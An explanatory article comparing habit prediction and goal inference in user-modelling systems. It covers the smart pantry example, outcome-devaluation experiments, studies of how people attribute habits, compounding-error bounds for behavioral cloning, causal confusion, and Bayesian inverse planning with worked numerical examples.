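# Habit Prediction and Goal Inference in Systems That Model What Users Want

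## Two ways to model what a user wants

Many computer systems model their users. A streaming service ranks films for a viewer, a robot arm helps a person with limited movement reach a cup, and a software assistant offers to finish a task that someone has started. Engineers build these models in two main ways. Habit prediction forecasts a person's next action from their past actions. Goal inference estimates the goal that best explains those actions, so that the system can help the person achieve it. The two approaches often agree about recorded behavior but differ when conditions change.

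*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with an imaginary appliance called the "smart pantry". The example also appears in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), which sets out a formal model of people on online platforms. The pantry records what its owner eats, is supposed to learn her preferences, and orders food to match. Its maker has no stake in selling groceries and prospers only if she likes the appliance enough to buy another or recommend it. The pantry works well for most foods. She never runs out of milk, and she occasionally receives a sample of something she had never heard of and turns out to like.

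She eats Doritos, a brand of tortilla chips, whenever they are in front of her. She knows this, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house, as a compromise between wanting chips and wanting her clothes to fit. The pantry records only that the Doritos disappear. It replaces the small bags with large ones, then adds more large bags, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to. If researchers asked what the appliance was worth to her, she might say she badly wanted it gone.

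Companies sell products with some of these features. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that certain Samsung refrigerators would recognize food and recommend orders from the grocery service Instacart.

The pantry "merely learns what you will eat", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. The fault is hard to find because an engineer who checked the pantry's forecasts against the owner's behavior would see that they were correct. More data would make the forecasts more accurate without fixing the fault. Kleinberg and colleagues call the missing step inversion, which means working back from behavior to the mental state behind it, and compare it to sonar. A submarine crew has only the times at which sound pulses return. The crew can convert those times into distances because the speed of sound in water depends in a known way on temperature, pressure and salinity. Eating data need a comparable theory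 of how wants turn into actions.

They also need a decision about whose wants count. The paper uses "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and it concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. A designer who sides with the dieting owner against the snacking owner has therefore made a judgment that she could not have derived from any amount of eating data.

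### What each approach takes in, estimates and puts out

A habit predictor takes in a record of situations and actions, such as what was on the shelf, what time it was, and what the user ate. From this it estimates a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The policy might put the chance that she eats Doritos at 90 percent when a large bag is open in the evening. A product built on these predictions orders whatever she will probably eat. The standard method is behavioral cloning, in which a program adjusts its policy to reproduce the recorded actions as closely as it can, without representing why she took them.

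Goal inference starts from the same record and adds a set of goals the person might have and an assumption about how someone with a given goal would behave. It then estimates which goal fits the record best. The goal is often expressed as a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score representing how much the person wants it. For the pantry's owner, the score might rise with the pleasure of a snack and fall with each pound gained. The system then chooses an action that scores well, which may be something she has never done before. Inverse planning, a common version of goal inference, uses a formula from probability theory to estimate which goal would have made the observed actions sensible.

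Goal inference solves the pantry's problem only if the designer's assumptions allow for temptation. If the designer assumes that people eat what is best for them, the most likely explanation for the empty bags is that the owner loves Doritos without reservation, and the pantry keeps ordering the same large bags. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could survey a small sample of users about what they regret eating, then apply the results to similar people. In their invented example, owners aged 50 strongly wish they had stopped at a handful of Doritos a week, while athletes aged 18 have fewer mixed feelings. The researchers add that a partial answer is still useful. A pantry designed to allow for several explanations of the Doritos could supply fruit and vegetables freely and restock the chips more cautiously.

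A habit predictor might have done equally well if it had been trained on a different record. The owner restrained herself at the shop, so a pantry that copied her shopping and ignored her eating would have kept buying a few small bags. It would have served her goal without representing it. The outcome therefore depends on which behavior the designer records, as well as on which of the two approaches the designer chooses.

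The pantry is also subject to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. Its early records came from a kitchen with a few small bags. When the pantry orders large bags, it creates conditions that those records didn't cover, then counts the extra eating as new evidence of demand.

### Habits in the person and habits in the model

The word "habit" has two senses here. A person may act from habit, without first deciding to, and a system may learn a pattern in a person's behavior, whatever produced it. A program that clones a chess player's moves has learned such a pattern, even though the player thought hard about each move. Conversely, a goal-inferring system may be modeling a driver who is going home out of habit. "Habit prediction" describes the system's method and implies nothing about the user's state of mind. That state of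 mind still matters, because goal inference assumes that actions serve goals, and this assumption is least reliable when people act from habit.

Psychologists use experiments to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, and Miller, Ludvig and colleagues give the usual criterion in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. An action is goal-directed if an animal changes it when the action stops producing the outcome, or when the animal stops wanting the outcome. If the animal keeps acting the same way in both cases, the action is a habit.

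The best-known procedure is the outcome devaluation test. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats first learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the lever was absent during this pairing, so the rats never experienced a press that led to bad food. When the lever came back, the apparatus delivered no food, so the rats could not learn from new experience that pressing now led to food that made them sick. Any drop in pressing had to come from combining two things the rats already knew, that the lever produces this food and that this food causes sickness. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with extensive training kept pressing.

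The result suggests that neither of the two ways of modeling a user is better for rats in general. A habit predictor trained on the lever presses would predict that every rat keeps pressing, but only the extensively trained rats did. The others stopped, as a goal model that included the new aversion would predict for every rat.

Researchers disagree about what builds a habit. Some think it is reward. On this account, the brain keeps a running average of how much reward each action has brought in each situation and favors the actions with high averages, without representing the outcome itself. Computer scientists call this model-free reinforcement learning, in contrast to model-based learning, which uses a model of the world to predict consequences. The stored average explains why the rats keep pressing the lever after the food goes bad, because it was high before and nothing has happened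 at the lever since to lower it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes how well this account fits the older theory of habit, and *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* uses reward learning alone to simulate devaluation tests after 1 to 40 training sessions.

Miller and colleagues argue instead that repetition is enough to form a habit. In their model, a goal-directed controller learns from reward, while a separate habit controller strengthens whatever action the animal takes often, regardless of the outcome. They simulated a choice in which option A gave a reward half the time and option B never did, then swapped the odds after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon preferred B. The habit controller kept favoring A long after the swap, until the simulated animal had been choosing B consistently.

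*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) later reported evidence for such a signal in mice. The mice learned to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In a region called the tail of the striatum, dopamine release tracked how unexpected a movement was given the sound, and did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. Artificially boosting this signal as the mice chose made them more likely to repeat that choice for that sound. In the paper's computer model, a learner driven only by repetition never mastered the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. Combining it with a reward-driven learner made learning faster than reward alone did. This is good evidence that repetition contributes to learning, though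 one task in mice doesn't show how much of everyday human habit it explains. Behavioral cloning more closely resembles the repetition account, because it also learns from what someone did without recording how it turned out.

Researchers have found it hard to induce habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that tried and failed to make behavior more habitual through extra practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They trained 107 students for either one day or three to press keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same amount of money, and then announced that gold would now cost them money. Extra training did not make the students more habitual. About 66 percent clearly adjusted their behavior, and the share was higher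 after three days of practice (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the gold as less unpleasant, which suggests that the announcement had not fully registered with some of them. The team found a similar link when it reanalyzed two earlier studies that had used food.

So a person who keeps pursuing something apparently worthless may be acting from habit, or may still want it. De Houwer (2019) argues in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that the difficulty comes from the definition, because calling an action habitual means claiming that no goal drives it, and experimenters struggle to show that a goal is absent. A system that has only a log of actions has even less evidence. None of this shows that human habits are rare. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues themselves expect habits to appear when something hampers deliberate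 control, and cite experiments in which people responded habitually when forced to answer fast and regained control when given longer.

### How human observers handle habit

The leading theories hold that people model one another by goal inference. An observer assumes that others plan sensibly and infers what they want from their actions. Gershman and colleagues asked whether observers drop that assumption when conditions favor habit.

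In the first experiment, 264 adults watched a character on a map take the shortest route from work to home, either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened, and they predicted which route the character would take next. If people believe that repetition forms habits, more of them should expect the old route after eight trips than after two. The results showed this effect, but it was small. After two trips, 94 percent predicted the shortcut, compared with 86 percent after eight. In a study of virtual mazes cited in the paper, most people missed half of the shortcuts that opened up after nine repetitions. When participants learned that the character had kept to the old route, 43 percent of the two-trip group and 57 percent of the eight-trip group explained it with words such as "routine" or "autopilot".

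Two follow-ups showed that people had the concept of habit but hardly used it in this setting unless prompted. In the first, 51 people read that a commuter called Bob might have formed a habit. Their estimates of the chance that he would miss the shortcut rose as the number of days he had commuted increased from 5 to 100, leveling off near 50 percent. The average correlation between days and estimates was 0.57. In the second, which did not mention habit, 33 other people showed a correlation of 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

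A story about a door knob gave a different result. A new employee hears that his office door jams if he turns the knob counterclockwise, and participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise, so in the second case participants leaned toward expecting the mistake he had just heard about. Haste strengthened the effect. For an employee used to counterclockwise knobs, the average was 64 if he hesitated first and 33 if he grabbed the knob at once. Preoccupation had a similar effect. Averaged over both types of home knob, predictions fell from 67 for a focused employee to 54 for a preoccupied one.

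Observers also explained and judged the mistake differently depending on the man's habits. In one version, he jams the door and traps a colleague for the day. When his knobs at home turned counterclockwise, 32 of 41 participants attributed the mistake to habit. When they turned clockwise, 27 of 41 called it an accident and 5 thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. A separate group rated his blame at 48 out of 100 on average when he had the matching habit and 69 when he didn't.

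The answer is therefore a qualified yes. Observers stopped assuming that a person had planned when the action was a quick, familiar movement made under pressure, but they mostly kept that assumption for a journey. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute habits less often than they should, but their experiments used maps and short stories and did not measure how often real commuters or office workers act from habit in the same circumstances. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* provides better evidence for this suspicion. It compared what drove people's behavior with what they thought drove it, in an online study of helping (809 adults) and a study of everyday coffee drinking (112 students). Habit strength predicted behavior at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants' explanations favored the inner states. Paying them for accuracy did not correct this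 error, and they made it about other people too. A system that asks users to explain their actions may therefore get answers that understate the role of habit.

People see automatic behavior more readily in some settings than in others. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) asked 2,962 Americans about their interactions over the past week. On average, participants judged that the other person had acted automatically in 44.5 percent of them, with responses clustered near 30 and 70 percent. Many of the examples came from shops and customer service, where people do follow scripts. In a second study, participants rated how scripted the speakers seemed in 90 short video clips, and the ratings from two random halves of the participants had an average correlation of 0.94. This agreement shows that people share a sense of what automatic behavior looks like,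 but not that they are right about the speakers.

### New situations, user error and drift

Habit prediction and goal inference differ in how they handle new situations, user error and drift. The shortcut on the map is a new situation. A habit predictor still forecasts the old road, and it may well be right about what a tired commuter will do. A goal-inferring system can give better advice by recommending the shortcut, which also leads home and is quicker.

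The jammed door is a user error. A system that clones the employee's behavior will turn the knob the wrong way too. A system that assumes he always acts on purpose may conclude, as those 5 participants did, that he meant to trap his colleague.

Drift is change over time in a person's circumstances, habits or goals, and the spoiled food reproduces it in the laboratory. If a rat has stopped pressing the lever, a policy learned from its old presses is out of date, and so is an estimate that it wants the food. A system that uses either one needs new evidence to correct it, which the recorded presses don't contain.

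## Predicting the next action from past behavior

Behavioral cloning fits a policy to a record of situations and the actions taken in them. For example, a woman adjusts her living-room lamp at nine every evening. Over ten evenings, she sets it to 20 percent brightness six times and to 80 percent four times. The policy the program has to choose is a single number p, the probability that she picks the dim setting.

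The usual rule is to choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Multiplying many probabilities gives inconveniently tiny numbers, so programs add their logarithms and maximize

Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. For the lamp the sum is 6 log p + 4 log(1 − p). It equals −9.84 at p = 0.9 and −6.93 at p = 0.5, and it peaks at −6.73 when p = 0.6, the proportion in the recording. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network, and one set of internal numbers produces the forecasts for every situation. Language models learn to predict text with the same objective, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

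A cloned policy can use recordings directly instead of a trained network. In *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, by Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), the program finds recorded stretches that resemble what has just happened, calculates which blend of them best reproduces the recent past, and applies the same blend to the actions that followed those stretches. Like a network-based policy, it uses neither a reward nor a target path.

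An assistant can use the forecast to perform the action itself, suggest it, or put it at the top of a menu. The choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a correct automatic action saves ten seconds and a wrong one takes sixty seconds to undo, acting automatically saves time on average only when the forecast probability is above 60/70, or about 86 percent. A wrong menu entry wastes almost no time, so a much lower probability is enough to justify one. The cloned policy doesn't provide estimates of the harm from mistakes, or show whether the person wants the action done for her. For example, a reliable forecast that someone will play the piano at eight doesn't imply that she wants the assistant to play it for her.

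### One forecast for several goals

The lamp's owner has two goals that the recording leaves out. She dims the lamp to watch a film and brightens it to read. Her overall behavior is a mixture of the two:

P(a | s) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) P(g | s).

The probability of action a in situation s is the weighted average of its probability under each goal g, where the weight is how likely that goal is in that situation. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, describe next-action predictors for household robots in these terms. Such a predictor learns the overall probability of the action directly, without separately estimating how likely each goal is or how likely the action is under each goal.

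The assistant can go wrong when it turns the mixture into one action. Many programs that output a number, such as a brightness or a steering angle, learn by minimizing the squared error, so they predict the mean. For the lamp, the mean is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 percent, a setting she has never chosen and one that is too bright for the film and too dim for the book.

A policy that keeps the full set of probabilities avoids this mistake, since it puts 60 percent on the dim setting and 40 percent on the bright one, but it can still go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that on film evenings her first act is to dim the lamp 60 percent of the time and pick up her phone 40 percent, while on reading evenings she brightens the lamp 60 percent of the time and picks up her phone 40 percent. The mixture gives 40 percent to the phone, 36 percent to dimming and 24 percent to brightening. An assistant that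 acted on the top forecast would bring her the phone, even though she is more likely to adjust the lamp under either goal and the phone helps with neither.

More information about the situation can reduce the problem. If the recording also includes whether the television is on, P(g | s) moves close to 0 or 1 and the mixture nearly reduces to the behavior for one goal. A predictor with enough context can therefore behave as if it had inferred the goal. Adang and colleagues explicitly assume that the recent history is enough to identify the expert's next action, an assumption that fails here if the predictor knows only that it is nine o'clock.

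The mixture also combines the probability of each goal with the owner's preferences for that goal, although the two can change separately. If she gives up films for a month to study, P(g | s) changes, but the brightness she likes for reading stays the same. A system that stored the two parts separately could update one and keep the other, while a cloned policy has to relearn the mixture from new evenings of data.

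### Small errors that grow

A cloned policy creates its own distribution shift as soon as it acts, just as the pantry did by ordering large bags. Ross and Bagnell calculated in 2010 how many mistakes this can cause, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Let e be the policy's error rate per step in the situations that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about eT of them. But one mistake can lead to a situation that the recording doesn't cover, and there the policy may be wrong at every remaining step. The policy has T chances to make that first mistake, each with probability e, and up to T more mistakes can follow, so the total can be on the order of eT².

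For e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT is 1 and eT² is 100. The second figure is an upper bound, which would mean an error at every step. The chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 63 percent, and if the policy never recovered from its first slip, it would make 37 mistakes on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it uses the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own previous prediction. For a sequence of two symbols, in which a slip makes everything wrong until a second slip reverses it, his formula gives about 29 mistakes. A policy that is 99 percent accurate on the recording can therefore be wrong about 30 percent of the time in use.

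Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first clones the expert, then runs the cloned policy. The expert says what she would have done in each situation the policy reached, and the program adds those answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the data covers the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The extra penalty is then at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterward. With u = 1 and an error rate of 0.01, the bound is 1 again.

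This improvement disappears if a single mistake can ruin the whole task, because u is then as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The error rate in the new bound is also measured in situations the policy itself reaches, where a low rate may be harder to achieve. In a product, the "expert" is the user, who would have to keep explaining what she would have done in situations the assistant created.

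### When the length penalty disappears

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic penalty is not inherent in cloning. Their result concerns an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and a program that maximizes the sum of logarithms given above. If the set of policies the program can choose from includes the expert's, the expected shortfall in total reward is at most

8R log(2N/δ) / n.

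Here R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recordings and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The recording length T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recordings keep the shortfall below 0.1, whether each recording lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, the two are in the same situations, so the chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Maximizing the sum of logarithms keeps that chance low. The two results are compatible because the older bound starts from an error rate per step and assumes the worst about what follows. In tests with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall.

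If every step earns its own reward, R grows linearly with T, and so does the bound. Using a separate policy for each time step adds another factor of T to the bound, because N then grows exponentially with T. Experts who vary their actions, as people often do, are harder to copy, and the number of recordings needed can still grow with T² when every step earns a reward.

A user model is most likely to break the condition that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without this condition, the error relative to the best available policy can grow in proportion to T for any method that adds up step-by-step prediction losses. Another estimator avoids this growth in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

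In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found a matching pattern. They trained simulated walkers, including a dog and a humanoid, to copy experts. The experts had full information about the body's state, while the copies had only a few recent observations. As tasks lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, cloning fell behind sharply and DAgger less so. Foster and colleagues had seen little such effect in similar tasks where the copy had the same information as the expert. An assistant is more like Song's copies, because the lamp's owner knows whether she is about to read and the program doesn't.

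Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a different problem because Foster's argument treats any difference from the expert as a disagreement, and a program that estimates an angle will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which small disturbances die out on their own and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. Even in these systems, a smooth, deterministic copy can make errors in use that are exponentially larger, as T grows, than its errors on the recording. The recording fits two sets of physical laws, and a copy that imitates the expert well enough to be stable under one is unstable under the other.

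This result applies to any method that learns from the recording alone, including methods that infer a reward from it, so inferring goals does not remove the difficulty by itself. Knowing how the system responds to actions can remove it, and the proof relies on the program not knowing this. The result is also a worst case, since the simulated walker in Foster's tests had continuous actions and showed no penalty.

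Simchowitz and colleagues found that their result does not apply to some techniques common in robotics. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that this leaves fewer decisions at which errors can build up. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise and so need not be smooth or deterministic. Varied demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately exploratory data.

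In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) added the case of an expert who sometimes errs, and asked what a program needs to perform as well as the expert would without the errors. At an error rate of 5 percent per step, only about one 100-step recording in 170 is free of errors. Once the error rate exceeds roughly 1/T, where T is the number of steps in a recording, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with T, even if the program knows how often and in what way the expert errs. The growth is only polynomial if the program can ask the same expert what to do in situations the program itself reaches. In tests on language models doing arithmetic, asking the teacher during the model's own attempts worked much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy.

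### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on something that accompanies the action without causing it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from images of the windshield and dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well in the recording, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the program hasn't braked. A program trained with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

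De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the player's previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. People and game-playing programs often repeat themselves, so the previous action is a good clue to the next. In *Pong* the extra input lowered the prediction error on unseen recordings and also lowered the score in play. They found the same pattern in driving results published by Wang and colleagues, who had compared policies with and without the car's recent path as an input:

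| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

An engineer who compared only the prediction errors would have picked the worse driver. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version of this failure that involves previous actions.

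Part of the explanation is that what an action is evidence of depends on who took it. When a lamp's owner dims it, that is evidence that she is about to watch a film. If an assistant dims it by mistake, a cloned policy will still treat the dim room as a sign of a film, though it no longer reflects her plans, and may go on to lower the blinds. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes work from 2021 that calls such errors "delusions" and traces them to a policy treating its own past actions as observations.

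In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy to imitate an automated pilot, using about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight through forests. On unseen recordings, the median error of the policy's first commanded velocity was 0.02 meters per second, but in flight the policy failed all 60 missions. To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the command by 0.01 meters per second, while replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85, so the policy was mostly repeating its previous command. When Lee withheld that input, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

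One round of DAgger-style corrections raised success to 21.1 percent, but a second round lowered it to 12.8 percent. A hand-designed safety layer that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and overrides dangerous commands helped more, raising the success of the first-round policy from 21.1 to 52.2 percent. DAgger is therefore not guaranteed to help in practice, though Lee trained each version only once.

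Newer robot policies are less prone to this problem. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons. Policies that received a series of past images avoided the collapse reported in earlier studies, largely because they predicted long chunks of actions, but they still did much worse than a policy that was given the state of the task. The researchers then trained the network to count the buttons pressed, since the task required that information. Its counts became more accurate on unseen expert recordings but less accurate during its own attempts, and success fell from 55.5 to 19 percent. The researchers conclude that the recordings covered too few of the histories a robot can encounter. They instead gave the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that clumsy and smooth attempts would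 look alike.

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a person reaching for a cup that always stands next to a bowl. A robot learning from this may use the bowl to locate the cup, and its actions will be right until someone moves the bowl. An explicit goal of reaching the cup would help only if the designer or the data had already distinguished the cup from the bowl.

### What prediction does well

Despite these weaknesses, prediction requires much less from the designer than goal inference does. People can often easily demonstrate a task for which nobody can write a good reward function. A cloned policy also doesn't need a list of goals. Patel and Chernova note that existing home assistants that infer goals need a complete list of them, along with past actions labeled with the correct goals, and that labeling the actions takes a lot of work or many questions to the user.

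A predictor also doesn't need a theory of how sensibly people act. It can forecast a habitual slip, such as the office worker turning the door knob the wrong way, from past behavior alone. This makes cloning useful for imitating people as they are, as in models of human players or next-action predictors trained on phone use.

Prediction also captures timing and personal variations. In Patel and Chernova's example, someone has coffee with cream and sugar at eight every morning. A predictor can learn the time and the ingredients from her routine and have everything ready beforehand. The goal-inferring systems Patel and Chernova review start from the same expectations for everyone and wait for evidence, so they can recognize that she is making coffee only after she has begun, and cannot anticipate the cream before she reaches for it. When there are many possible goals, there may be little left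 to help with by the time such a system is confident. A goal-inferring system could learn that she wants coffee at eight, but it would have to learn this from her history, as a predictor does.

The system built by Adang and colleagues is easy to inspect and correct because it keeps the recorded demonstrations. An engineer can trace an action to the demonstrations behind it and delete any bad ones. Refitting then takes seconds, compared with hours for a typical neural policy. In their tests on simulated and real robots, the method was competitive with large pretrained networks.

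## Inferring the goal behind an action

Unlike a cloned policy, inverse planning keeps a separate probability for each goal and revises it after each action.

Suppose a household robot helps a man who uses a walking frame. Each morning he leaves his bedroom for either the kitchen, to make tea, or the garden. The corridor outside his bedroom forks. The left branch is a minute quicker to the kitchen, and the right branch is a minute quicker to the garden.

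### From an action to a belief

The calculation starts with a goal set, which lists the goals the system can consider, and a prior probability for each goal. Here the goals are the kitchen and the garden, each with a prior of 0.5.

A planner, a program that finds efficient ways to reach a goal, then assigns a value Q(s, a, g) to each action a in situation s under goal g. In this example, Q is minus the number of minutes he would still need to reach the goal. If the kitchen is three minutes away by the left branch and four by the right, the left and right values are −3 and −4 for the kitchen. For the garden, they are −4 and −3.

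People don't always take the better option, so the system also needs a model of their slips. The usual one is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a, g)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b, g)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β is the rationality level. At β = 0 he picks a branch at random, and at a very high β he almost always picks the quicker one. At β = 2, a man heading for the kitchen turns left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a man heading for the garden turns left with probability 0.12.

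Suppose he turns left. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of a left turn under that goal and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) P(g).

With β = 2, the belief that he is heading for the kitchen rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If he comes to a second fork with the same one-minute gap and again takes the kitchen side, it rises to 0.98. With β = 0.5, the first turn raises the belief only to 0.62 and the second to 0.73. Each turn multiplies the odds on the kitchen by e^β, so four turns at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one turn at β = 2.

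The robot can then choose the help with the best expected result. Suppose putting the kettle on saves the man four minutes if he wants tea but wastes six if he doesn't, because he has to come back and switch it off. Clearing the shoes from the hall saves him one minute either way. If the robot believes there is a 0.62 probability that he wants tea, putting the kettle on saves an average of 0.2 minutes, so the robot should clear the shoes. At 0.88, putting the kettle on saves an average of 2.8 minutes and becomes the better choice.

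Suppose builders have closed the corridor just past the second fork. This didn't happen on any earlier morning, so a policy cloned from his usual route has no basis for suggesting another. The robot can rerun its planner on the new map, with the probability that he is going to the kitchen still at 0.98. The quickest way is now through the living room, so the robot opens that door, although he has never gone to the kitchen that way.

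The change also affects what can be inferred from his actions. If the living room is now the only way to both the kitchen and the garden, a step toward it is equally likely under either goal, so the belief stays at 0.98. A predictor that had learned to associate turning back with the garden would wrongly switch its prediction to the garden.

### Recovering a whole reward function

Even if the robot knows that the man was heading for the kitchen, it can't tell whether tea is worth a ten-minute detour without a reward function that weighs tea against walking. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such a function from behavior. A single destination is a special case of a reward function, in which each step has a small penalty until the person arrives.

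*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with a policy assumed to be optimal and describes every reward function that would make it so. It also gives three algorithms for extracting a reward function, two of which require the complete policy.

Recorded human behavior is rarely optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) accounted for this by giving each whole sequence of decisions a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose a driver's reward falls by 1 for every minute and 1 for every left turn. A ten-minute route with no left turns scores −10, and an eight-minute route with three left turns scores −11. The model then makes the first route e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second. To learn the two penalties from recordings, a program adjusts them until the model's routes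 have the same average number of minutes and left turns as the driver's. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to driving and also used it to infer drivers' destinations from the first part of a route.

A later variant, maximum causal entropy, extends the idea to actions whose results depend partly on chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation at the time.

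A program may not need the true reward function to do well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. A program that matches the driver's average minutes and left turns earns the same score as the driver, whatever the penalties for each are. But this holds only for the roads on which the program matched her. If a bridge closes, the penalties matter again because they determine which remaining route she would prefer.

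### Evidence that people infer goals this way

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether inverse planning describes human judgment. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals. The researchers described the dot as an intelligent alien. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

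Participants took into account routes that the dot could have taken but didn't. In some mazes, a solid wall forced the dot to go around whether it was heading for A or B, and participants rated those goals about equally. In others, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around anyway, participants rated B as less likely.

The second experiment showed 16 other people a longer path and asked which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of three inverse-planning models and a simple rule based only on the latest step. The table gives the correlations.

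| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment is the closest to an assistant's problem because participants had to predict what the alien would do from a starting point that wasn't in the record. When the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, participants expected it to do so again. The model that allowed for a stop along the way made the same prediction. But if a commuter passed the same market every day out of habit, the model would still infer that she wanted to stop there.

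The results are good evidence that people infer an agent's goal from the efficiency of its path, but weaker evidence that they use any particular calculation to do so. In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model, and most of the difference came from a few trials designed to distinguish the two. No single model was best in all three experiments. The researchers had also told participants that the aliens were intelligent and had marked the possible destinations, so participants had much less to infer than observers do in ordinary life.

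### Combining actions with words

People often tell a helper only part of what they want and expect the helper to work out the rest. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built for this situation. CLIPS assumes that the person has made a plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions some of the plan.

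For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a noisily rational joint plan. A language model then estimates how likely the person's sentence would be as a short summary of steps in that plan. CLIPS multiplies this probability by the probability of the person's actions and applies Bayes' rule. In one household example, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The number of plates and the wording of the request together suggest that she wants three forks and three knives.

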